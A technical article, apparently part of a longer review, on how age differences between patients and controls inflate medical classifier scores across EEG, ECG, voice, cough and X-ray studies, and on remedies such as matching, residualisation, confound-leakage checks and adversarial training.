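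If the test includes patients and controls together and the patients are older, features that detect the disease should predict age somewhat even if ageing has no effect on them. With CAUEEG's age gap and groups of equal size, a score that responded only to the disease and had an AUROC of 0.85 would have a correlation with age of about 0.32. A study of 50 people would detect this correlation only about 60 percent of the time. If good diagnostic features seem unrelated to age in such a sample, the most likely reason is that the test was too weak to detect the relationship.

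Testing within the control group avoids this problem but leaves even fewer people. Reporting a confidence interval for the correlation also helps, because a non-significant p-value doesn't show how large the age effect could still be. A researcher would need nearly 400 people to show that a single feature's correlation with age is no larger than about 0.1 in either direction.

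## Does the same problem occur in heart, voice and imaging data?

Patients and controls also differ in age in many heart, voice and imaging datasets, and classifiers can use the difference to tell them apart. But age isn't always the most important shortcut. One network that detected hip fractures in X-rays scored almost the same after researchers matched people on age and sex, but its score fell to about chance when they also matched on details such as recent falls and the scanner.

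### Heart recordings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In their 2026 audit, Bindra and Panwar tested classifiers on 21,375 ten-second ECGs from 18,610 patients in PTB-XL, a public collection. The abnormal recordings came from people aged 64.95 on average, and the normal ones from people aged 52.04. This gap is about the same as in TUAB's evaluation set.

As with TUAB, they flattened the smooth background of the frequency spectrum and measured how much balanced accuracy fell. They then repeated the test on 698 pairs of normal and abnormal recordings from people of the same sex and no more than five years apart in age.

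| Model | Balanced accuracy, all | After flattening, all | Fall, all | Fall, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on the spectrum | 0.707 | 0.607 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| ResNet1D-Wang | 0.860 | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.312 |
| Inception1D | 0.866 | 0.508 | 0.358 | 0.311 |
| XResNet1D101 | 0.860 | 0.538 | 0.322 | 0.299 |

The last two columns show how much each model depends on the background of the spectrum, not how accurate its diagnoses are. For the ridge regression, matching removed about two thirds of the fall, so most of what the model gained from the background seems to have come from the background's link with age and sex. In TUAB, matching hardly changed the fall for the same kind of model.

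The falls also put a rough limit on how much accuracy the three neural networks can have lost through matching. Flattening can't push balanced accuracy much below 0.5, so a fall of 0.312 means that ResNet1D-Wang must have scored at least about 0.81 on the matched pairs, compared with 0.860 on everyone. By the same reasoning, the other two lost no more than about 0.06. If ages vary as much within each group as they do in TUAB, a network that made full use of age should lose about 0.03. That loss is within the limits for all three networks, so they may have used age fully or not at all.

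The large drops that remain after matching are weak evidence that the networks relied on the background. Each heartbeat produces a sharp spike that spreads over many frequencies, and the straight line Bindra and Panwar fitted to the spectrum typically explained only 27 percent of its variation. Flattening an ECG therefore also distorts the shape of the heartbeat, and the networks may have been unable to process the flattened signal. Bindra and Panwar call the ECG analysis a proof of principle.

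### Parkinson's disease measured by phone

The mPower study of Parkinson's disease had a much wider age gap. It ran entirely through an iPhone app, released in March 2015, and was open to any adult in the United States. *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* (Bot, Suver and colleagues, 2016) describes tasks such as saying "Aaaaah" into the microphone for up to ten seconds, or walking 20 steps while the phone's motion sensors recorded the movement. Participants themselves reported whether a doctor had diagnosed them with Parkinson's.

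In the mPower walking data, the volunteers without Parkinson's were mostly young. *Crowdsourcing digital health measures to predict Parkinson’s disease severity* (Sieberts, Schaff and colleagues, 2021) gives average ages of 60.6 ± 10.7 years for 660 patients and 34.7 ± 14.2 for 2,155 controls. If ages were normally distributed, age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.93. The walking classifiers that Chaibub Neto and colleagues tested on mPower data with restricted shuffling had AUROCs somewhat above 0.81, so they probably did worse than a classifier using only age would have.

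Chaibub Neto and colleagues estimated that these classifiers would have scored about 0.66 without information about age and sex. That is probably too low, because they attributed the whole score from restricted shuffling to age and sex, and part of that score can come from the disease. They later tried three ways of removing the age signal from the mPower classifiers. Matching removed it, weighting people by how common their diagnosis was at their age removed only part of it, and subtracting each feature's trend with age failed.

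Sieberts and colleagues ran a contest on the walking data and scored the entries against controls of similar age. A baseline model using only age and sex had an AUROC of 0.627. Of 36 entries, 14 beat this baseline, but only two did so significantly, partly because the test set was small. The best entry scored 0.868, so the walking data seem to contain a strong sign of Parkinson's that age can't explain. Another smartphone study, *Heterogeneous digital biomarker integration out-performs patient self-reports in predicting Parkinson’s disease*, also found AUROCs above 0.85 in every age group over 35.

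The contest results are still open to some doubt. Patients did the walking task more often than controls, so the number of recordings was a clue to the diagnosis, and matching on age doesn't remove it. The top models' predictions also did not differ significantly according to whether patients had just taken their medication, although the medication treats the symptoms that affect walking. Among people aged 75 and over, the age-and-sex baseline beat all the top entries.

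Matching on age doesn't prevent subject leakage either. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) used mPower recordings from men only and matched Parkinson's patients and controls exactly on age. When recordings from the same man were in both the training and test sets, the classifiers learned to recognise individuals. The finger-tapping classifier also showed significant signs of detecting Parkinson's, but the voice classifier did not.

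### COVID-19 in coughs and voices

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from sound. By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that this was possible, 44 of them with scores above 0.90 (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022, *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*).

In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2021) deliberately created an age gap to test its effect. They first trained and tested a network on recordings of coughs, breathing and speech from infected and uninfected phone app users of similar ages. They then repeated the experiment twice, once with only uninfected people younger than 39 and once with only uninfected people older than 39, as the comparison group. The middle column is calculated from the number of people in each age band.

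| Uninfected people | AUROC of age alone (calculated) | AUROC of the network (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in age to the infected | about 0.5 | 0.71 (0.65–0.77) |
| All over 39 | 0.87 | 0.80 (0.74–0.84) |
| All under 39 | 0.71 | 0.65 (0.58–0.71) |

When the uninfected people were all older, the score rose by 0.09. Age probably explains most of this rise, because the network scored only 0.70 among people in their forties and 0.74 among those in their fifties, about the same as in the balanced experiment.

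When the uninfected people were all younger, the score did not rise, possibly because the network detected infection less well in younger people. In the balanced experiment, it scored 0.65 for people aged 16 to 39 and 0.76 for those aged 40 to 59. An age gap can therefore exist without inflating the overall score if it also makes the test cases harder.

#### The UK study

Coppock and colleagues analysed a much larger dataset, which the UK government had commissioned to check the early claims. It contains recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had a positive laboratory test for COVID-19. When they split the data randomly into training and test sets, their best network had an AUROC of 0.846 on recordings of people reading a sentence aloud.

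They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched exactly on sex, ten-year age band, recruitment method, and six variables describing symptoms and asthma. On this set the AUROC fell to 0.619 (0.594–0.644), losing about two thirds of its margin above chance. Training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635.

Matching doesn't account for the entire fall, because the two scores come from networks trained on different parts of the data. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) gives a more detailed breakdown for a simpler audio classifier. It scored 0.80 with a random split and 0.73 on a deliberately difficult test set, which included extra people from unusual groups, such as infected people without symptoms. On a matched subset of that test set, it scored 0.60.

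Age was only one of the shortcuts available. The infected people were younger, with a median age 12 years below that of the uninfected. If ages had a standard deviation of about 15 years in each group, age alone would give an AUROC of about 0.71. Pigoli and colleagues' counts show that two other variables were much stronger:

| Variable | Infected people | Uninfected people | AUROC of the variable alone (calculated) |
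|---|---|---|---|
| Reported at least one symptom | 97% | 23% | 0.87 |
| Recruited through the national testing service | 99% | 4% | 0.97 |

These differences came from how the study recruited people. The national testing service mainly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with an infected person. Most of the uninfected participants came from a survey that invited people at random, whether or not they felt ill. A network that could detect a cough or a blocked nose would therefore do well, even if it couldn't distinguish COVID-19 from a cold.

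Coppock and colleagues also built a test set to resemble the general population, with the same age distribution in both groups and equal numbers of men and women, but symptoms still differed between the groups. In one version, 65 percent of the infected people and 20 percent of the uninfected had symptoms. The audio network scored 0.733, while asking whether someone had any symptoms would have given about 0.725. A classifier that used reported symptoms and demographics scored 0.757, and adding the audio raised its score to 0.787, so the recordings contributed a little extra information.

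### X-rays

COVID-19 research also produced an extreme case of the age shortcut in images. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, warned that several chest X-ray models had been developed with adult COVID-19 patients and with children aged one to five as controls. A model can score well on such data by distinguishing adults from children. Matching by age can't fix this, because the two groups have no ages in common.

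The hip fracture study is more informative because the researchers matched on more and more variables. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, trained a network on 17,587 hip X-rays and tested it on others, 207 of which showed a fracture. They then made smaller test sets by choosing one X-ray without a fracture for each X-ray with one, in four different ways:

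| How they chose the X-rays without a fracture | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) |
| Also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner | 0.53 (0.47–0.59) |

The change in the second row is small even though the published averages imply that people with fractures were about 14 years older than the others. That difference would give age alone an AUROC of about 0.68. If the network had fully used age and combined it with an independent sign of fracture, its score after matching on age and sex should also have been about 0.68. The observed score was 0.76, so the network seems to have made little use of age.

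The network's score depended much more on how the hospital had handled the patient. Hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. A network could also detect many of these variables in the X-ray. Badgeley and colleagues could identify the scanner model from the image with an AUROC of 1.00, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. A doctor who suspects a fracture is probably more likely to ask for an urgent scan, so signs of urgency in the image can partly reveal the doctor's suspicion.

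The most closely matched X-rays without a fracture may also have been harder to classify, since they came from people who had been treated much like fracture patients. But Badgeley and colleagues also tested a network that Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from Adelaide, and it scored 0.99 both before and after matching. Although that dataset had fewer variables to match on, the result suggests that a network that has learned to detect fractures can keep its score after matching.

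### Why matching on age alone can mislead

A classifier can pass an age-matched test without detecting the disease. Suppose a voice classifier relies on two unrelated cues, age and hoarseness, and that hoarseness is more common among the patients only because of how the study recruited them. If age alone gives an AUROC of 0.71 and hoarseness alone gives 0.85, the best combination gives 0.88. Comparing each patient with a control of the same age removes the age cue but lowers the AUROC only to 0.85, which could be mistaken for evidence that the classifier detects the disease.

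Good results within age bands can also be misleading. *SympCoughNet*, a COVID-19 classifier that uses both coughs and reported symptoms, had an AUROC of about 0.94 or 0.95 in each of three age bands. The reported scores were lower among people who shared a symptom such as a sore throat or cough, for example 0.79 for a new continuous cough and 0.85 for any cough. Its scores within age bands are therefore weak evidence that it can tell COVID-19 from another illness with similar symptoms.

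Another variable's effect can also be mistaken for an effect of age. In the hip fracture data, matching on age and sex increased the share of controls with a recent fall, because older people fall more often. The share rose from about 19 to 34 percent (calculated from the published totals). If the AUROC had dropped at that step, the cause could have been age or signs of a fall. When age is closely linked to the hospital or the reason for a test, a drop in the score after age matching is ambiguous in the same way.

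Researchers can look for these problems by extending the age-only baseline to everything else they know about each person. Pigoli and colleagues trained a classifier on background information alone. It scored 0.95 with a random split, compared with 0.80 for their audio classifier. On the matched test set, it scored 0.59 and the audio classifier scored 0.60. For an EEG dataset, such a baseline could include hospital, recording date and medication as well as age and sex. If it still scores above chance after matching, some of these shortcuts remain.

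Matching on every available variable would also be a mistake, because some variables are effects of the disease. Matching dementia patients and controls on memory test scores, for example, would remove much of the difference that a dementia classifier is supposed to detect. Coughing is also an effect of COVID-19, but Coppock and colleagues had a practical reason to match on it. People can report a cough in a questionnaire, so an audio test is useful only if it adds information beyond their answers.

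## Should a model be kept from using age, and can it be?

Whether a model should use age depends on its purpose. A clinic that wants to know who is likely to develop dementia should use every reliable predictor it has, and age is one of the best. But anyone who claims that the EEG contains a marker of dementia has to show that recordings distinguish patients from healthy people of the same age. A classifier that mostly estimates age can't support that claim, and it adds little for a clinic that already knows its patients' ages.

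### When age is useful information

Removing age can make a prediction of risk worse. Hessler, Tucha and colleagues (2014), in *Age-Correction of Test Scores Reduces the Validity of Mild Cognitive Impairment*, used scores on a short cognitive test to predict which people aged 65 and over without dementia would develop it within three years. The scores predicted this less well after they were corrected for age. A corrected score shows how someone compares with others of the same age, but an 85-year-old who is average for that age is at higher risk than an average 66-year-old.

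The risk at each age should come from the population in which doctors will use the model, not from a research dataset. In *Deconfounding age effects with fair representation learning when assessing dementia*, Zhu, Novikova and Rudzicz (2018) trained a network on DementiaBank, a public collection of recordings in which people describe a picture. The network classified 93.6 percent of people over 80 as having dementia. Such a high rate may suit a dataset with many old patients, but most 80-year-olds don't have dementia.

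Age also affects how a doctor should interpret the EEG itself. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{disease, age})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no disease, age})}.$$

Both factors on the right can change with age. The following example uses invented but plausible figures for a test that detects a slow alpha rhythm:

| | Age 60 | Age 80 |
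|---|---|---|
| Risk of dementia before the test | 1% | 15% |
| People with dementia who have slow alpha | 60% | 60% |
| Healthy people who have slow alpha | 5% | 30% |
| Risk of dementia if alpha is slow | 11% | 26% |
| Risk of dementia if alpha is normal | 0.4% | 9% |

Slow alpha is much stronger evidence of dementia at 60 than at 80, because few healthy 60-year-olds have it, but an 80-year-old with slow alpha is still more likely to have the disease. Without their ages, a model would have to give both people the same risk. If it had learned from equal numbers of 60- and 80-year-olds, that risk would be 24 percent, more than double the correct figure for the 60-year-old.

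A similar ambiguity occurs in brain scans that measure glucose uptake. *Study of the Influence of Age in 18F-FDG PET Images* compared a healthy 78-year-old with a 58-year-old who had Alzheimer's disease. Their average readings were almost identical, at 0.618 and 0.614. After a correction for age, the healthy person's reading was higher, at 0.874 against 0.855. This is only one pair, but the correction also made the difference between patients and healthy people more statistically significant across the whole sample.

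### How an adjustment can remove signs of disease

Healthy ageing changes the EEG directly, for example by slowing the alpha rhythm. Age also raises the risk of dementia, which changes the EEG too. A good adjustment would remove the effects of healthy ageing and keep those of dementia, although both are more common in older people. Recruiting young controls complicates this by making the link between age and diagnosis stronger in the dataset than in the population.

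An adjustment that removes everything correlated with age will remove some of the disease signal too. Suppose that dementia shifts an EEG feature by one standard deviation and that healthy ageing doesn't affect it. In CAUEEG, where the dementia patients are older, a regression on age across both groups would include part of dementia's effect in the age trend. Subtracting that trend would remove nearly 30 percent of the difference between the groups and lower the feature's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.69.

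Deleting a whole component of the signal can also remove more than information about age. The aperiodic component changes with age, but when Bindra and Panwar flattened it in TUAB, their networks got worse at distinguishing normal from abnormal recordings even among people of similar age.

### Testing what the EEG adds to age

A researcher who wants to keep age in the model can still test whether the EEG contributes anything. The test compares a model that uses only age with one that uses age and an EEG score $s$:

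$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = f(\text{age}) \qquad \text{against} \qquad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = f(\text{age}) + \gamma s.$$

$P$ is the probability that someone is a patient. If $\gamma$ is clearly above zero, the EEG score contains information that age does not. A score that only estimates age from the recording should fail this test, because an estimate adds nothing once the model has the exact age.

For this test, the score $s$ must come from a classifier trained on other people. The function $f$ must be flexible, because if risk rises steeply after 75 and $f$ is a straight line, an EEG estimate of age could make up for the poor fit. Such an estimate could also make up for errors in recorded ages. Both models should include sex, hospital and any other known differences.

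Testing $\gamma$ is a better way to detect a disease signal than looking at the change in AUROC. In the earlier CAUEEG example, adding a disease signal of 0.70 to age raised the overall AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.85. With 50 patients and 50 controls, the 95 percent interval around 0.82 is about ±0.08, so a rise of 0.03 would be easy to miss. By a rough calculation, a test of $\gamma$ in the same 100 people would detect the signal almost nine times in ten.

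The TUAB studies that added age to an EEG classifier measured what age contributes beyond the EEG, so they don't show how much the EEG improves on a prediction from age alone.

### Subtracting the age trend

The most common way to remove age is residualisation. For each feature $x$, the researcher estimates how much it changes per year of age and subtracts that trend:

$$x' = x - \hat\beta\,(a - \bar a).$$

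Here $a$ is the person's age, $\bar a$ is the average age, and $\hat\beta$ is the slope from a linear regression of the feature on age.

The researcher should estimate the slope $\hat\beta$ from the training data alone, separately in each fold of a cross-validation. If the slope is estimated from the whole dataset, data from the people in the test set affect the features the classifier trains on, so the test is no longer fair. *JULEARN* (Hamdan, More and colleagues, 2023) describes this mistake as a common cause of inflated scores and provides software that automatically refits the correction in every fold.

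#### Using only the controls

Estimating the slope from controls alone avoids mistaking the effect of disease for that of age. Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011) proposed this for MRI scans in *Age Correction in Dementia*. They estimated the effect of healthy ageing at each point in the brain from 79 controls, then subtracted it from the scans of those controls and of 80 people with Alzheimer's disease. A linear classifier's accuracy rose from 83 to 85 percent, with 24 people misclassified instead of 27.

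The two groups had almost the same average age, so removing an age shortcut can't explain the improvement; age had instead been adding noise. Before the correction, the misclassified patients were younger on average than the misclassified controls, presumably because healthy older people's brains had also shrunk. This difference disappeared after the correction. The gain in accuracy is small, but it was similar (82.4 to 84.3 percent) when Dukart and colleagues applied the correction only to people whose scans they had not used to estimate it.

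They also showed how a standard adjustment can hide disease. When they included age as an ordinary variable in a comparison of brain tissue, the 25 oldest patients showed no significant loss relative to the controls. When they corrected for age using only the controls, the same patients did show a loss, including in the hippocampus, a region important for memory.

Estimating an age correction from controls requires a large enough sample. With 30 controls whose ages vary as much as CAUEEG's, sampling error in the age slope would typically shift the corrected difference between patients and controls by about 0.2 standard deviations in each feature, compared with about 0.06 for CAUEEG's 459 controls. If few controls are as old as the oldest patients, the correction also depends on the age trend continuing unchanged beyond the ages used to estimate it.

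#### When the trend isn't a straight line

Linear residualisation assumes that a feature changes by the same amount every year. If a feature is stable until age 65 and then falls by 0.1 standard deviations a year, a regression fitted to controls whose ages are spread evenly on either side of 65 would estimate a fall of 0.05 standard deviations a year at all ages. The correction would remove only half of the two-standard-deviation difference between healthy 65-year-olds and healthy 85-year-olds. It would also make 45-year-olds look one standard deviation lower than 65-year-olds, although the feature does not change between those ages.

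A curve or a smooth function can fit such a feature better, but correcting the average doesn't remove changes in how much people vary. If a feature becomes more variable with age, people with extreme values in either direction will still be more likely to be old. Sarisik and colleagues used a linear correction based on controls, and their classifier still labelled most young patients as having schizophrenia and most older ones as having depression.

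### When the correction puts information back in

Residualisation can also add information about the confounder to the features. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed this by shuffling each feature among people before residualisation, which destroys any real link with the outcome. In one test, a small decision tree used shuffled features from bank data to predict which customers would open a deposit account. Its AUROC was 0.48 without residualisation and 0.99 with it.

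This test was deliberately extreme, because the "confounder" that Hamdan and colleagues subtracted was the outcome itself. But they also simulated weaker confounders, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the outcome, and found signs of leakage in five of ten datasets. Leakage affected decision trees, random forests and neural networks, but they found no evidence of it in linear models.

#### How the information gets in

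One cause is limited precision. Suppose a sleep feature counts how often someone woke up, and the correction subtracts 0.01 for each year of age above 70 and adds 0.01 for each year below. Someone who woke 12 times then gets a corrected value of 11.90 at age 80 or 12.05 at age 65. Since every original value was a whole number, the digits after the decimal point reveal the person's age. A decision tree can split the data on such tiny differences. In a heart-disease dataset with two yes-or-no features, again with the outcome as the confounder, Hamdan and colleagues found that correction raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.99 and shrank the tree from 117 nodes to 5.

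Cha and colleagues noticed the same risk in sleep research. Their own correction for age could rank people with the same original value by age. They recommend different models for counts and for values with a fixed range.

Features with skewed or otherwise uneven distributions can leak information even when they are perfectly precise. Subtracting a trend aligns the averages of two groups but not the shapes of their distributions. If young people's values form one narrow peak and old people's form two separate peaks, aligning the averages can move the young peak into the gap between the old ones. A decision tree can then identify young people by their values in that gap. Small leaks from many features add up. Hamdan and colleagues again used the outcome as the confounder and corrected 100 random skewed features. A random forest then explained 23 percent of the variance in the outcome, though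 it was unrelated to any of the original features, compared with none when the features were bell-shaped.

#### A clinical example

Hamdan and colleagues then tried to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.71, which rose to 0.86 after they removed the effects of age, sex, education and a depression score from the features. When they removed only the effect of the depression score, the AUROC was 0.91, and it was 0.84 with shuffled features. Most of the forest's apparent performance had come from information about depression that the correction had added to the features.

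Fitting the correction on controls didn't stop the leak, since the random forest still scored 0.79 on shuffled features. The leaked variable was depression rather than age, and it leaked because it had a correlation of 0.61 with ADHD. Age has a correlation of about 0.53 with diagnosis in CAUEEG, so combining residualisation with a random forest could realistically cause a similar leak there.

If accuracy rises after the correction, the researcher should repeat the procedure with shuffled features. A score above chance then indicates a leak. A score at chance makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one of the simulations by Hamdan and colleagues, the leak depended on how the feature and the confounder varied together, and ordinary shuffling hid it. They know of no procedure that can exclude leakage completely.

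It also isn't always obvious that a result needs checking. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that predictions of cognitive test scores from speech improved slightly after age, sex and education were removed. It attributes the improvement to leakage, since removing useful information should have made the predictions worse.

### Changing the training data instead

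Matching the ages of patients and controls in the training set leaves the features unchanged. Its main drawback is a smaller sample. *Discriminative Sleep Patterns of Alzheimer's Disease via Tensor Factorization* (2019) started with sleep recordings from 3,852 people in two large studies and kept 83 with Alzheimer's disease and 331 controls.

That study matched people on a propensity score, the probability of having the disease, estimated from age, sex, ethnicity and conditions such as depression, diabetes and stroke. This lets researchers match on many variables at once, but two people with the same score can differ in age. A 72-year-old with diabetes might match a healthy 78-year-old, so researchers should check the ages in the matched groups. Matching on depression could also remove part of the disease signal, because depression can be an early sign of dementia.

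Weighting keeps everyone in the training set but makes training depend heavily on a few people, such as the oldest controls. On DementiaBank, weighting lowered the accuracy of Zhu and colleagues' network from 77 to 70 percent, and residualisation lowered it to 74 percent.

### Training a network against an age predictor

Residualisation needs features that exist before training, but a neural network learns its features during training. Adversarial training addresses this by adding a second network, which is trained to predict age from the first network's features. The first network is trained to diagnose the disease while making those features useless for predicting age.

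Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, used this method to detect HIV infection from brain MRI scans. The 122 patients averaged 51 years of age and the 223 controls 45. In simplified notation, their network solves

$$\min_{\text{features, diagnosis}}\;\max_{\text{age predictor}}\;\; L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda\,\text{corr}^2(a, \hat a),$$

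where $L_{\text{diagnosis}}$ is the diagnostic error, $\hat a$ is the predicted age, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of removing age. The age predictor tries to increase the correlation and the feature-learning part tries to reduce it. As Dukart and colleagues had done with regression, Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlation only in controls, so that the network would lose signs of healthy ageing but keep those of the disease.

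Across all participants, balanced accuracy was 71.6 percent for an ordinary network and 74.1 percent for the adversarial one. On a subset in which patients and controls had similar average ages, the ordinary network fell to 68.4 percent while the adversarial one reached 74.2 percent. Most of the gain was among younger people. In the younger half of the subset, the ordinary network detected 36 percent of the HIV patients, and the adversarial network detected 63 percent. The age matching was imperfect because the controls' ages still varied more than the patients'.

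The choice of group also mattered when Zhao and colleagues predicted adolescents' sex from brain scans, with stage of puberty as the confounder. On a subset matched for puberty, an ordinary network scored 87.3 percent. Removing signs of puberty found across both sexes lowered the score to 83.3 percent, whereas removing only those found among boys raised it to 88.5 percent. Using girls instead gave 84.3 percent, possibly because few of the girls were at an early stage of puberty. Removing age from a dementia classifier would likewise require controls whose ages cover those of the patients. Zhao and colleagues warn that if one group is entirely older than the other, no method that relies on the data alone can be guaranteed to remove the bias.

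#### The speech study of dementia

Zhu and colleagues had tried adversarial training two years earlier, using 413 features of speech and language. They used two datasets: 395 picture descriptions from DementiaBank, and 245 transcripts of interviews and other talks by 17 famous people, eight of whom had dementia. To measure reliance on age, they split people into a younger and an older group and added the difference in false-alarm rates to the difference in rates of missed patients. The table gives the DementiaBank results:

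| Method | Accuracy | Difference in errors between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Linear residualisation | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Quadratic residualisation | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Weighting | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training, simplest version | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training, with an autoencoder | 0.75 | 0.11 |

The autoencoder version also had to reconstruct the original features, to keep the network from discarding too much. This version was 2.56 percent less accurate than the unadjusted network. On the famous people's speech, the two adversarial versions in the table lost 1.54 percent in accuracy, which was not significant. Adversarial training made errors more even across ages with a small loss of accuracy.

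Zhu and colleagues conclude that the lost accuracy had come from age. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they trained the age predictor on patients and controls together, so the network may have discarded signs of dementia that were more common in older people. It is also unclear how much information about age the features contained. A network trained to predict age was off by 15.5 years on DementiaBank, where guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by only about 7. The study doesn't include a test on patients and controls of the same age, which would have been more informative.

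#### Is the age information really gone?

Adversarial training shows only that one age predictor failed, so Zhao and colleagues afterwards trained a new one from scratch on the controls' features. Its predictions had a correlation with true age of 0.95 when it used the ordinary network's features and 0.12 when it used the adversarial network's. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) used adversarial training to remove other confounders from models that predict age, but suppressed them only partly.

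EEG researchers have also used this method, but for privacy. *NeuroPriv* (2026) found that classifiers could identify age group, sex and individual people from the compact features that a wearable EEG device might transmit. Its adversarial network is designed to hide age, sex and identity while keeping the information the device needs for its task. Even if it does this well, the same approach may not make diagnosis fairer.

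### Reducing only the main age trend

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, argue that making a network blind to age may remove medically useful information. Their method reduces how much the network's errors rise or fall with age, without trying to hide age from it.

The method starts from how difficult each image is for the network, $g = |p - y|$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of disease and $y$ is 1 for patients and 0 for everyone else. After one pass through the training data, older patients were easier to classify than younger ones, and older people without the disease were harder. This is what one would expect from a network that treats old age as a sign of disease. The method then works as follows:

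1. Fit a straight line to difficulty against age, separately for people with and without the disease.
2. Give full weight to people near the line and less to those far from it, so that unusual cases have little influence.
3. In each later batch of training images, estimate the slope $\hat\beta_y$ again with these weights and add its square to the training error.

The full training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} C_y\, \hat\beta_y^{\,2},$$

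where $C_y$ is larger when the batch covers a wide range of ages, because the slope is then more reliable.

Kurian and colleagues tested the method on two collections of chest X-rays. The task was to detect an enlarged heart in MIMIC and fluid around the lungs in CheXpert. They measured how much the odds of a positive prediction changed per decade of age among people with the same diagnosis, first with the original ages and then with training and test sets that differed strongly in age:

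| Training method | MIMIC, original ages | MIMIC, strong age shift | CheXpert, original ages | CheXpert, strong age shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32% | 32% | 18% | 18% |
| Adversarial | 22% | 32% | 12% | 18% |
| Resampling by age | 31% | 38% | 12% | 16% |
| Slope penalty | 18% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

The new method had the most even results in every column, and its average AUROC was only 0.003 lower than that of ordinary training on MIMIC and 0.002 lower on CheXpert. Adversarial training lost nearly all its benefit when the ages shifted. Resampling did little on MIMIC, perhaps because it made all ages equally common in training but left older people more likely to be patients.

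The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the measure in the table is close to the quantity the method trains the network to reduce. Both capture only a steady trend with age within each diagnosis, so a network could score well on both and still treat the middle-aged differently from the young and the old. Even the improved MIMIC network remained clearly dependent on age, and Kurian and colleagues don't report how well it separates people of the same age.

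### Which remedies have been tried on EEG?

Most of the evidence for the more advanced methods comes from other kinds of data:

| Remedy | Tests on EEG | Tests on other data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear residualisation | Sleep: small gain for Cha and colleagues. Waking: strong age pattern remained for Sarisik and colleagues | MRI, speech |
| Matched training data | Sleep recordings in Alzheimer's disease | Phone data in Parkinson's disease |
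| Adversarial training | Wearable EEG, for privacy | MRI, X-rays, speech |
| Filtering out network weights | Ten students, with identity as the confounder | CT and other scans |
| Slope penalty | None by Kurian and colleagues | Chest X-rays |

Wang, Wu and Xing (2018) introduced the filtering method in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks*. They train a network normally, retrain its last layer to predict the confounder, and set the weights that change most to zero. On EEG recordings of students watching confusing and clear lecture videos, with student identity as the confounder, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 75.0 percent. The data covered only ten students watching ten videos each, so the result is weak evidence even for removing identity, and it doesn't show that the method would work for age.

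Keeping a model from using age might work differently for EEG than for chest X-rays, because healthy ageing and dementia both slow the alpha rhythm. A method that works when age and disease affect different parts of an image may have to discard useful information about the disease when both affect the same rhythm.

### Why an age-blind model still needs an age-matched test

A model that doesn't receive age, or from which a researcher has tried to remove it, can still give older people higher scores. Residualisation even makes age part of the calculation. If a classifier adds up corrected features with weights $w_j$, its score is

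$$\sum_j w_j x'_j = \sum_j w_j x_j - (a - \bar a)\sum_j w_j \hat\beta_j.$$

The last term depends only on age. If the estimated slopes are too shallow, the score will still be biased towards classifying older people as patients, and if they are too steep, it will be biased towards classifying younger people as patients.

You can't tell from the overall AUROC which has happened. When Fischer and colleagues added age-corrected features and averaged more models, their overall AUROC rose while their age-conditioned AUROC fell. A leak could have a larger effect. In a dataset like CAUEEG, a random forest that recovered exact ages from the decimal places of its features could score 0.82 without detecting dementia at all, but it would score only about 0.54 on patients and controls within two years of each other in age.

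An age-matched test can also show that a correction has done less harm than it seems. In the earlier example of a feature that responds only to dementia, correcting for age across both groups lowered the overall AUROC from 0.76 to 0.69. But the correction subtracts the same amount from the values of people of the same age, so it doesn't change how they rank, and the AUROC among them would still be 0.76.

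Some brain-age researchers already take this precaution, because the brain-age gap can still vary with age. *Association of Sleep Electroencephalography-Based Brain Age Index With Dementia* matched each dementia patient with comparison patients who were of the same sex, were within five years of the patient's age, and had the same type of sleep study.
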